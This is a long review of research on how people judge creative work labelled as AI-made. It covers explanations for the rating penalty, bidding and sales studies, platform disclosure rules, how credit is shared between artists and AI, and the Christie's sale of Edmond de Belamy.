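Some people believe that only humans can be creative, and a good AI picture challenges that belief. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, propose that such people protect their belief by rating AI art lower. If so, those who hold the belief most strongly should mark AI art down the most.

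In each of four experiments, people saw or heard two works, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made, and said which inspired more awe. Whatever the labels said, both works had the same real origin. Hedrih (2023) describes the four samples in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*.

| Experiment | People | Works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 Dutch students | Two pieces of music by AI |
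| 2 | 298 UK residents | Two paintings by people |
| 3 | 404 UK residents | Two paintings by AI |
| 4 | 800 UK residents | Posters of artworks |

In all four experiments by Millet and colleagues, work labelled as AI-made inspired less awe. People in the third experiment also answered five questions about whether creativity is uniquely human, and the difference in awe came entirely from those who scored high on this belief. In the fourth, which was preregistered, the difference was again larger among people who held the belief. People also thought the AI-labelled work was less creative, and Millet and colleagues argue that this is why it inspired less awe. As with authenticity, the effect could run the other way, since people may call a picture creative because it moved them.

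These results show who penalises AI work but not why. A person who sincerely thinks that machines can't create will rate an AI picture as less creative without feeling threatened by it. Hedrih notes that the experiments did not identify strong believers' reasons. The experiments also didn't assign people their beliefs, so those who think creativity is uniquely human may differ in other ways, such as caring more about art or disliking technology.

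To test the defensive part of the theory, researchers would have to make AI seem more threatening and see whether the penalty grows. Raj and colleagues came close to doing this when they had some readers first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. That should alarm anyone who believes only humans have feelings, but the penalty didn't change reliably.

### Expecting less

An AI label may also change how people look at a work. Someone who expects little from AI might skim the story, or hunt for clumsy phrases they would forgive in a human writer. If so, the label should affect readers' attention, and it should lower ratings only when they see it before reading, since someone who has already finished the story can't read it less carefully.

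There is some evidence that people pay less attention to works they believe a machine made. In the fourth experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 85 students rated paintings on many scales and reported how much attention they had paid to the emotions in each one. They reported paying more attention to emotion in the paintings labelled as human-made, and rated those paintings higher for positive emotions and lower for negative ones. *Dream machine* (2026) also refers to gaze-tracking studies in which people looked longer at paintings they believed a human had made.

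Zhang and colleagues planned to test whether attention to emotion changes the size of the penalty. They told half the students to think about each painting's story and feelings and the other half to study its technique. The two groups reported the same focus, so the instruction failed. The researchers instead used a mediation analysis they had not planned, which is a weaker test for the reasons already described. For example, a student who finds a painting moving will naturally report having attended to its emotions.

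In an experiment described by PsyPost, people looked at a painting of tsunami survivors. Those who thought AI had made it found it less vast and less challenging to their usual ways of thinking, and felt less awe and empathy. They may have looked less deeply, or been less willing to be moved by a machine's picture of suffering.

Two results suggest that expectation isn't the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning that AI had. The label couldn't have spoiled their first impression, although it may have led them to look again more critically. The prize-winning human stories that Raj and colleagues used also received the full penalty when labelled as AI-made, so the label can't work only by making readers notice faults typical of AI writing.

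### Moral objection

A person can think a picture is excellent and still give it a low rating as a protest. They may believe that companies trained the generator on artists' work without permission, or that it will put illustrators out of work. In that case, the low rating doesn't measure how good they think the picture is.

In their third experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the role of worry about jobs. They gave 120 students 40 pairs of paintings, with one painting in each pair labelled as painted by a company's employees and the other as created by AI. One group read that the company might buy the AI to lighten its artists' workload, and the other read that it might replace artists with the AI to save money. The students then chose which painting in each pair was more creative, more beautiful and more refined, and which they preferred.

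Both groups favoured paintings labelled as human-made, but the group that read about replacement favoured them much more. The gap between the groups was 1.26 standard deviations for preference and 1.04 for creativity, several times the usual label effect on writing. Both groups saw the same paintings with the same labels, so these differences can't come from a general belief that AI paints badly. Creativity ratings can evidently reflect people's opinions about employment.

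The size of the effect may be partly due to the setting. The students believed they were evaluating a product and that a good result for the AI could lead to artists losing their jobs, so they had a reason to vote against it that an ordinary reader of a poem doesn't have. The comparison group read that AI would make artists' lives easier, and this good news may have raised the AI's scores and widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a response to threat, but it can't show whether the students were worried about the artists or themselves.

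Training AI on artists' work is perhaps the more common complaint, but researchers don't seem to have tested its effect in a similar way. They could show everyone the same AI-made picture, tell half that the artists in the training data had agreed and been paid, and tell the rest that nobody had asked the artists. If the penalty were smaller in the first group, some of it would come from moral objections to the training.

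Moral objection is consistent with the finding that a human co-author did not reduce the penalty, which other explanations have trouble accounting for. If people rated AI work lower because they saw less mind or effort behind it, a human co-author should have reduced the penalty, but someone who objects to any use of AI has no reason to be more lenient.

### Which explanations survive

The explanations differ in how well researchers have tested the supposed cause, as opposed to measuring it and looking for a correlation.

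| Explanation | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a mind | Narrator, human traits for the AI, human co-author (Raj and colleagues) | No reliable change in the penalty |
| Effort | Time and money behind the AI (Zhang and colleagues) | Gap narrowed on three of four ratings, but the AI also seemed more advanced |
| Human uniqueness | Nothing; Millet and colleagues measured beliefs | Larger penalty among believers |
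| Expectation | Instructions about what to notice (Zhang and colleagues) | The instructions did not work |
| Moral objection | Consequences for artists' jobs (Zhang and colleagues) | Much stronger preference for the human label |

The idea that people value contact with a mind has the most support from correlations and the least from experiments that tried to change that sense of contact. The last experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives it some support. Students rated the novelty and usefulness of practical ideas, such as making belts from a flexible resin, and the AI label made no significant difference. This is easier to explain if people care about the mind behind a work of art but not behind a practical idea than if they always reward effort or resent AI in general. However, only part of the sample of 102 saw labels, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence against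 an effect on novelty. The data were about 1.8 times as likely if the label had no effect on novelty as if it had one, compared with about 5 times for usefulness.

Effort seems to be at most a minor cause of the lower ratings for short fiction, though it may matter more for pictures. Expectation may contribute, but it can't easily explain why ratings drop after people have already judged the work. The belief that creativity is uniquely human helps predict who will penalise AI art, but it is still a guess that these people are defending a threatened worldview. The jobs experiment shows that moral concerns can lower ratings, but not how often they do so when nobody has brought them up.

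Several of these explanations can be true together. One reader may rate a poem lower because they miss the sense of a person behind it, another because they are angry about training data, and a third for both reasons. A reader might also call the poem "inauthentic" because it seems effortless, because no one felt what it expresses, or because making poems with AI seems dishonest. Perceived authenticity could therefore account for most of the penalty statistically while combining several different causes.

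A mixture of causes would also help explain why the remedies tried by Raj and colleagues didn't work. If four causes contributed equally to a penalty of 0.33 points, removing one would shrink it by only about 0.08 points, a change their experiments were too small to detect reliably.

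## Do lower ratings change what people read, buy and pay?

People who rate AI work lower may still read it, click on it or buy it, because a rating doesn't commit them to anything. In the *Struggle Premium* survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work, but none of them had to spend anything. Economists have often found that what people say they would pay differs from what they do with their own money.

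The evidence that an AI label lowers the price of art has the same weakness, because the people who valued AI-labelled paintings less in Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment were not buying them. Researchers have sold a short story and computer games under both labels for real money, but they don't seem to have done this with a picture.

### Bidding for the end of a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 wrote the story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer whose biography everyone read first. The researchers let half the participants believe Brown was the author and told the other half it was ChatGPT.

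The story stopped as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then stated the most they would pay to read the ending, out of a 50-cent bonus, and the longest they would spend copying out text to read it, from zero to six minutes.

Abel and Johnson used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which gives people a reason to bid what the ending is worth to them. The researchers draw a price at random after the bids are in. Only people who bid at least that much get the ending, and they pay the drawn price. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. If she bids 10 and the price is 15, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her. If she bids 30 and the price is 25, she overpays by 5 cents. Her bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding exactly 20.

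| Measure | Average when credited to Brown | Change when credited to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment offered | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Most work offered | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0–10) | 6.88 | −0.79 |
| "Deserves to be published in a top literary journal" (0–10) | 4.58 | −0.78 |

The AI label lowered the combined assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the differences in payment, work and reading time could all be due to chance. The label may still have changed how people read. Readers who believed ChatGPT wrote the story were about six percentage points less likely to remember who said a particular line.

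Abel and Johnson conclude that a bias in ratings may not carry over into what people pay, but their study was too small to reliably detect the drop in bids that would be expected if it did. Among their participants, a story assessment one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower bids by about 0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents. The margin of error on the difference in bids was about ±2.5 cents, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the full 1.3-cent drop. An 80% chance of detecting a drop that size would require about 2,400 people per label, and Abel and Johnson had 327. Their results do rule out a drop of more than about 15%.

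The researchers later asked all participants whether they would have bid differently under the other label. While 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Most of the first group said human writing was more meaningful, and 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. This group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but their bids under the two labels were almost the same. The group had only about 240 people, and the margin of error on their bids was roughly 4 cents, so the study could have missed a moderate preference. Still, their bids showed no preference as strong as their stated opinions.

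The timing of the bids may also have helped the AI story. People bid halfway through, when they already wanted to know what happened next, and that curiosity doesn't depend much on who wrote the story. A shopper who sees "written by AI" on a cover isn't curious about the ending yet. Abel and Johnson also point out that the bids were private, while some people might pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

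### Bidding for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used the same bidding method in a market with more than 1,600 small computer games. Participants designed some of the games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For the other games, a language model wrote the instructions, with no person involved. Players bid up to a dollar to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on.

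Players who weren't told who had designed the games bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones. Among players who were told, the gap was 6.0 cents. Disclosure barely helped the human designers, although players correctly recalled the label for 92.8% of games. Some players also learned that the human designer would receive whatever they bid. This made no detectable difference to bids for human games, though it should have raised them if many people wanted to protect creative workers' incomes, as they told Abel and Johnson.

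The experiment is a weak test of a preference for purely human work, because AI wrote the code for every game. Players chose between a game by "another participant who worked with an AI" and one by "an AI on its own". Players who penalise joint work as much as AI work, as Raj and colleagues' readers did, would have had no reason to favour the human designers. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because a p-value of 0.79 for a change of 0.8 cents implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations of the bids. That margin is just wide enough to include a label effect of the size usual for short fiction.

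It is also uncertain whether ratings predict what people will pay. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated texts by four unnamed language models and bid for access to them. Participants had consistent preferences about style, but their ratings of aesthetic quality did not reliably predict their bids. All of the texts were by AI, so the result does not show how labels affect ratings or spending.

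### Books with AI text that nobody disclosed

Sales records avoid the problem of small stakes because buyers are spending their own money. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,419 self-published genre novels, published between January 2023 and March 2026, through the AI-detection program Pangram and matched them to Amazon sales. The sales shares below cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days.

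| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Sales per book (no AI text = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 100 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 83 |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 53 |

The last column follows from the other two. Books with a lot of AI text sold on average about half as many copies as books with none. That gap is far bigger than any effect of labels on ratings, but it doesn't necessarily mean that readers rejected AI writing.

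However, none of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so buyers had no label to react to, though they might have suspected some books from the preview or cover. The comparison also doesn't hold the work constant. The heavily flagged books came from different people, some of whom were publishing dozens a year under several names, perhaps with little editing or advertising. If those books sold badly because they were dull, the figures reflect a difference in content.

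Timing also explains some of the gap, but not all of it. AI text became common late in the period, when the number of new books was growing much faster than total sales and the average book was earning less. Even when Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked books only against others of the same genre and quarter, those with a lot of AI text made up 20% of all books but 10% of the top 5%.

The detector also makes mistakes. In its developer's tests, Pangram flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones. If each passage of a 200-passage human novel independently had a 0.04% chance of being flagged, about 8% of such novels would have at least one flagged passage and land in the middle group. Chance errors would almost never push a human novel past 25%, but the detector could repeatedly flag the work of an author whose style resembles a chatbot's.

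AI text that detectors miss matters more for the comparison. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced, and Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned imitations in the earlier experiment. If books by the most skilful AI users are classed as having "no AI text", that group gains books that sell well and the heavily flagged group is left with those that sell poorly.

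People still bought these books. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and one of them sold 80,431 copies in a year. Chakrabarty and colleagues speculate that some readers may have bought these books only because the use of AI was not disclosed, but they have no data to test this.

### When a platform starts requiring labels

A new disclosure rule gives researchers a before and an after. Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects, began requiring creators to declare their use of AI in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after, using a method called difference-in-differences:

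effect = (AI projects after − AI projects before) − (other projects after − other projects before)

Subtracting the change in other projects removes the effect of anything that affected the whole site, such as a bad year for pledges. After adjusting for project type, funding goal and the creator's record, AI projects raised about 25% more than others before the rule and about 25% less afterwards. Their funding relative to other projects therefore fell from about 1.25 times to about 0.75 times, a drop of 39.8%. The number of backers fell by 23.9%.

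The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. They had done so during the previous year, which supports the assumption, but something else could still have affected AI projects at about the same time as the rule. Generative AI was spreading quickly, and backers may have tired of it, or many weaker AI projects may have launched.

Wang and Liang's definition of an AI project adds to the doubt. They counted any project whose title or description contained a word such as "ChatGPT" or "machine learning", including gadgets that run on AI as well as comics drawn with it. These projects made up 14.9% of the sample. If that share was the same after the rule, there were about 3,060 of them in that year, and only 1,185 carried a statement that the creator had used AI. More than half of the group whose funding fell would then have had no label. The 39.8% figure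 is therefore better evidence that AI projects lost favour on Kickstarter than of a label's effect.

On TikTok, the estimated effect is much smaller. Carney, Riveros and Tully's *Made with AI* (2024) compared how audiences responded to posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that disclosed AI got 7 to 8% fewer likes. Likes could have fallen because viewers reacted to the disclosure or because TikTok showed the posts to fewer people. The team also ran eight preregistered experiments with results in the same direction, which makes a reaction by viewers more likely.

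*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from an unnamed video platform. Plays and likes for AI videos fell after a disclosure rule was introduced, but labelled AI videos did better than unlabelled ones. The researchers suggest that openness reduces distrust, but it is at least as likely that creators who follow the rules also make better videos.

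Laboratory experiments on social media find much larger effects. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School showed almost 700 people identical posts with different labels. For emotional posts, an "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points, according to Sørensen in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. The two kinds of study measure different outcomes, but how much attention people pay to the labels probably explains much of the difference in results. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, says many platforms make labels easy to overlook, and cites Meta figures showing that about 0.006% of users engaged with them.

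### Clicks on advertisements

Advertising lets researchers observe real behaviour and, at least in principle, control who sees a label. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Telling people that AI was involved cut clicks by 31.5%, a result that The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes to a field test. A drop that large would more than cancel the AI ads' lead. If 100 people in 10,000 clicked on the expert's ad, up to 119 would click on the AI's ad without the label, and about 82 with it.

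MediaScience, an advertising research firm, tested four kinds of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans, and none reliably changed how much people liked the ad or which brand they chose. The firm ran the test with MediaPet, an AI video business, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, so the result favors a partner in the research. If the four label groups and the unlabeled group were equal in size, the margin of error for comparing any one label with no label is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the test can't rule out a small negative effect.

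People can also react to AI work that nobody has labelled. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion display ad views, found that AI-made images drew more clicks than human-made ones only when they didn't look like AI. People may be less likely to click when they think AI made an image, but images that look like AI may also just be worse.

### Which method shows a real change in behaviour

The best test would show the same work to everyone on a live platform, display the AI label to a random half of them, and record what people do. Any reliable difference between the halves would come from the label, and people would be spending their own time or money without knowing they were being studied. The ad field test comes closest to this, but an advertising network may show each version of an ad to the people most likely to click on it, which can undo the random assignment. Clicks on product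 ads are also weak evidence of whether people would finish a novel.

Real-money bidding comes next. It keeps the work and the audience constant, but the sums are small and participants have agreed to read or play whatever they are given. Before-and-after studies of platforms record real behaviour on a large scale, but interpreting them requires assuming that nothing else changed for AI work at the same time. Neither sales comparisons without labels nor auction prices can isolate a label effect. At auction, each work sells under one description, and some bidders may be paying for its novelty.

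A streaming service could run the better test on music. Spotify already displays AI credits for some songs. It could hide them from a random half of listeners and compare how often each half skips, finishes or replays a song. Detecting a fall from 60% to 59% in the share of plays that reach the end would take about 38,000 listeners in each group, which is far more than any of the experiments on writing used but few for a service of that size.

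## Who gets the credit or blame when a person and an AI system make a work together?

Limited evidence suggests that newspaper critics tend to credit the artist for good AI art and blame the machine for bad AI art. If they do this regardless of what each contributed, they are using one rule for success and another for failure. Experiments with ordinary people have found different patterns.

### Praise for the artist, blame for the machine

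Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman (2025), in *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art*, analysed 39 pieces evaluating AI-based art, music and performance: 25 reviews, five contest reports, and nine features or blog posts. They appeared between 1993 and May 2023 in six newspapers, including the New York Times, the Guardian and the Finnish daily Helsingin Sanomat.

The researchers sorted passages by who the writer presented as the creative force, such as the artist, the AI or both. They also classed each piece as mostly positive or mostly negative, and looked for links between tone and who was presented as the creative force. Loivaranta did the coding, and a research assistant recoded some of the material as a check.

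Positive pieces usually emphasised the human's role. A Guardian critic called a portrait that Gillian Wearing made with AI "very much a work of art by Wearing". A Guardian reviewer heard "an announcement of human authority" in an album on which the musician Holly Herndon sang with an AI she had created, and compared the AI to a "cute pet on the leash of a human master".

Negative articles more often focus on the AI. When Ai-Da, a painting robot, produced a portrait of the Queen, the Guardian's art critic called it "yet another example of the cynical, transparent con that is AI art". Another writer was bored by the "mindless doodlings and droolings" of AI artworks and took them as proof that AI has no creative mind.

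Some admiring critics, however, credited the AI with showing them something new. One described a robot as "gracious and humble" in the only clearly positive piece in which the AI was the main creator.

Loivaranta and colleagues describe the pattern with words such as "often" and "mostly" instead of counts, and they cite four articles as examples of critics blaming AI for poor work. With so few pieces, chance could easily produce a similar pattern. Suppose ten of the 39 pieces were negative and six of those put the AI at the centre, compared with nine of the 29 positive ones. The shares would be 60% and 31%, but a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about one time in nine even if critics ignored quality when deciding whom to put at the centre.

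The same person judged both who got the credit and whether the piece was positive, so one judgment may have influenced the other. The search also missed reviews that didn't mention AI.

### Could the critics be right?

An artist who trains a system on chosen material, rejects hundreds of results and reworks the best one will probably make something better than a person who types one prompt and exhibits the first picture. Critics who credited the first work to the artist and called the second machine-made would be describing both accurately. Works credited to people would then get better reviews without any double standard.

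Alternatively, critics may first decide whether they like a work, then credit the artist if they do or blame the AI if they don't. Newspaper articles can't show which happened, because they don't independently record how each work was made. Researchers could ask artists for their prompts, rejected versions and edits, then compare strong and weak works that took similar amounts of direction. If critics still credited the artists more for the strong works, they would be applying a double standard.

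Critics may also have a principled reason to praise only people. The philosopher Noël Carroll distinguishes a work's success value, which is how well the artist achieved what they intended, from its reception value, which is its effect on the audience. Many of the reviewers thought AI has no intentions. If they are right, a work made by AI alone can have reception value but not success value.

This view also implies, though, that AI can't fail, because something with no aims can't fall short of them. The person who chose to show a dull exhibit would be responsible for it. Critics who blame the machine may only mean that it caused the dullness, as people blame the weather for a ruined picnic. But if they praise the artist for choosing a good result and don't blame the artist for choosing a bad one, they are judging the same act by two standards.

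### Calling the system a tool or an agent

The words people use to describe an AI system can change who gets the credit. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer whose shared code Obvious had apparently reused, got nothing, and much of the publicity credited the machine.

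*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case. About 320 people read a story about the making of an AI artwork. Half read that the AI was a tool used by a human artist, and half that it was an artist acting independently. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were: the artist who trained the program, the curator who picked the picture and took it to auction, the technologist who invented the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose paintings the program had learned from. They also divided $400,000 among the human parties.

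The table shows how much describing the AI as an "agent" rather than a "tool" changed each party's share. The figures are approximate Cohen's d values, calculated from the reported test statistics assuming the two groups were equal in size.

| Party | Change in responsibility | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | +0.29 | Not asked |
| Artist | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Technologist | +0.35 | +0.49 |
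| Curator | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Crowd | No reliable change | No reliable change |

In a study by Epstein and colleagues, calling the AI an agent moved credit from the artist to the machine and the people who designed it. The artist still received the most overall. However, the "agent" story also described the AI as doing more on its own, so readers may have given the artist less credit because of what the AI did rather than because of the human-like language. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

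The experiment also varied the outcome. Some people read that the work had sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it had broken copyright law and led to a fine. The outcome affected how much responsibility people assigned to the AI, the artist and the technologist. But the "agent" description shifted responsibility in the same direction in both cases, and the size of the shift did not differ reliably.

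If the same holds for readers of reviews, critics who call AI a tool in good work and an agent in bad work would lead them to give the artist more of the praise and less of the blame. Artists have a reason to encourage this, and critics may depend on artists to explain how a work was made.

### Useful text, harmful text

Outside the arts, people who use AI sometimes lose credit for good results but still get blamed for bad ones. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional blogger. Robin wrote a post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and people rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

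The table shows how using AI changed those ratings compared with writing the post without it. It leaves out Singapore because a programming error there spoiled the results for the group that read about a post written without AI.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
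| US | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using the standard model reliably lowered Robin's credit in all three countries. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of that credit in the UK and the US, apparently because people saw Robin's earlier work in the result. In China it restored less than half, and the difference between the two models there could have been due to chance. Neither model reliably lowered blame in any country, and both raised it in the UK.

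*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes people in Robin's position as "losing on both sides". But this asymmetry between credit and blame need not be unfair. People may think that credit requires effort or skill but blame requires only carelessness, and Robin was careless in every version, with or without AI.

This result goes against the critics' pattern, in which the human gets the praise and the machine gets the blame. Both findings may be right, because disinformation harms readers in a way that a dull painting doesn't, and Robin put in far less work than most exhibiting artists. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* describes a third pattern, from driving experiments in which people held an active AI assistant more responsible for avoiding an accident than for causing one. So people don't seem to have a general habit of blaming machines for failure and crediting humans for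 success.

### Work made with some help from AI

In 2023, a team at Columbia University ran an early test of how people value joint work, the last of its six experiments on AI labels. The 527 American participants saw a painting labelled as human-made or AI-made, then a different painting credited to "the artist Avery Taylor" working with an AI program. On average, participants valued the joint painting less than the one labelled human-made and more than the one labelled AI-made.

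Viewers' opinion of Taylor's contribution to a painting depended on how the painting they saw before it was labelled. They thought Taylor had done 54% of the work if the first painting was labelled AI-made, but only 37% if it was labelled human-made. The painting Taylor worked on and its description were identical in both cases. The same team had found a similar contrast in earlier experiments, where a painting labelled human-made seemed more creative after one labelled AI-made than after another labelled human-made.

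In the study by Raj and colleagues, each reader saw a single text, and readers penalised joint writing as heavily as writing by AI alone. Joint work may have landed in the middle for paintings because viewers who see two paintings with different labels have a reason to rank them, while a reader with one story has nothing to compare it with. People may also judge joint work differently in painting than in writing.

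The kind of help the AI gives matters too. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected 407 short essays and stories from online workers. Some had written alone, some had used ChatGPT to edit their drafts, and others had let ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these texts from one to five stars, and about half of the raters were told how the texts were made.

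| How the text was made | Effect of disclosure on essays | Effect of disclosure on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| ChatGPT edited the writer's draft | No reliable change | Lower rating |
| ChatGPT wrote the first draft | Lower rating | Lower rating |

Readers seem to tolerate AI editing in an argument more than in a story. Ratings fell modestly when raters learned that ChatGPT had drafted an essay, by 0.32 stars among those confident in their own writing and 0.23 among the less confident. Li and colleagues suggest that confident writers are harsher, but for these essays the 0.09-star difference is well within the margin of error.

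Telling raters that a writer had worked alone did not reliably raise ratings. But all the raters already knew that online workers had submitted the texts, and many probably assumed that people had written them unaided. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the label effect is a penalty for AI rather than a bonus for humans.

Disclosure also increased disagreement between raters about some texts, so a writer's score depended more on who judged the text. It reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the top-rated 10% and 20%, but barely changed the rankings of stories. Texts drafted by ChatGPT still tended to score higher than those by people working alone. That comparison is weak because the writers chose how to work, and better writers may have preferred one method.

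These texts came from GPT-3.5, an old model, but later research also suggests that people share out credit according to the amount and kind of help. In one experiment, 602 people read about a novelist who had received a little, some or a lot of help from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how much they considered the novelist the author, but whether it came from a person or an AI did not.

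For *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions. Together with the finding that people lose credit when they work with AI, this suggests that some of the credit goes to neither the person nor the AI.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers distrust headlines marked "AI-generated" because they assume AI did all the work. If a label doesn't say how AI was used, a writer who only used it to tidy a paragraph could therefore lose credit for everything else. This may be one reason writers are far less likely to disclose or credit help from AI than help from people, a finding cited in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025).

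### How makers judge their own work

People also give themselves less credit when they have used AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) measured how much love people saw in their own work, and compared their other reactions to a work made alone and a work made with AI. The table gives average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, from the second of its three studies, which had 250 participants in the UK.

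| | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| How creative the work is | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Shame | 1.40 | 1.66 |

Guilt and shame were higher for the work made with AI, but both averages were close to the bottom of the scale. The gap in quality disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much effort people thought they had put in, while the gap in authenticity remained.

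The AI's share of the work made little difference to how authentic people felt, with a correlation of −0.13 that accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Carson and colleagues suggest that any use of AI weakens the feeling of authenticity. But people chose which works to recall, so the works made alone and those made with AI weren't fully comparable. Fifty-nine people recalled a craft or hobby project they had made alone, while 25 recalled one made with AI.

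The third study tried to test whether people feel less authentic because they put less love into work made with AI. Carson and colleagues prompted some of the 200 participants to focus on their passion for the work they had made alone, and others to focus on the parts that felt routine. Both groups reported similar levels of love and authenticity, so the evidence linking the two is still only correlational.

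*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites evidence that people who work with AI rate their creative abilities lower and feel less responsible for their ideas. The low ratings may be accurate, because these people know what they decided and what they accepted from the machine, unlike people who are only told that their work involved AI. The ratings may also reflect the same prejudice that audiences show. To find out whether makers undervalue their contribution, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare their self-ratings with ratings by judges who don't know which method each person used.

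## Does AI-made work get press attention for its novelty rather than its quality?

Newspapers and magazines seem to cover some AI-made works mainly because a machine made them, but the evidence comes from a handful of famous cases and doesn't show how large the advantage is. Editors have room for very few of the works that artists finish each week, and they have a good reason to choose one that is the first of its kind. The first portrait by an algorithm to reach a famous auction house is news whether the portrait is good or bad, but the hundredth would need some other reason to be covered.

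People who complain about this novelty premium usually make three claims: that editors select a work because of its maker, that journalists word the story to make the work sound important, and that readers infer from the coverage that the work must be good. Any of these can be true without the others. *We must not let the art market hoodwink us* (Luke, 2018) devoted a whole column in the Art Newspaper to *Edmond de Belamy*, the portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500, and called it "epically dumb". The portrait's novelty got it into the paper, but the wording was not favorable, and few readers can have concluded that it was good.

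### How one portrait became news

The Belamy sale came about through a news story. A French collector, Nicolas Laugero-Lasserre, bought another portrait in the series for €10,000 directly from Obvious, the Paris collective behind it, and the website Artnet wrote about the purchase. *Will the market for artificial intelligence art take off?* (Carrigan, 2018) reports that Richard Lloyd, head of prints and multiples at Christie's, admitted he was no expert on AI and had learned of Obvious only from that article. Christie's then offered a portrait from the same series, and its price drew much more press coverage.

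Lloyd told Carrigan that pricing the work was difficult because too low a price could make it "seem like a novelty". Christie's estimated $7,000 to $10,000, close to what Laugero-Lasserre had paid. Bidding lasted more than six minutes and ended at $350,000, or $432,500 with fees, as Artnet News reported in *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*. The only lot in the sale that sold for more was a set of ten Andy Warhol screenprints, at $780,500.

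The winning bid was an extraordinary 35 times the high estimate. Press reports often gave the figure as 43 times, but that compares a price that includes fees with an estimate that excludes them.

Whether the Christie's sale was a "first" depends on the wording. Christie's claimed to be the first auction house to offer a work "created by an algorithm", a description that left out some earlier sales. Daniele and Song (2019) point out in *AI + Art = Human* that a work the artist Memo Akten made with DeepDream, a Google image program, sold for $8,000 at a benefit auction in February 2016. Art that runs on custom software had sold for much more, including a piece by the collective teamLab that sold for $240,000 in 2017.

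That claim relied on treating the program as the maker. *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, an article on Christie's website, described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". Epstein and colleagues later found that such descriptions shift credit from artist to machine. Yet in the Christie's article, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, a member of Obvious, said that if the artist is whoever creates the image, it was the machine, but if the artist is whoever has a vision and a message, "then that would be us".

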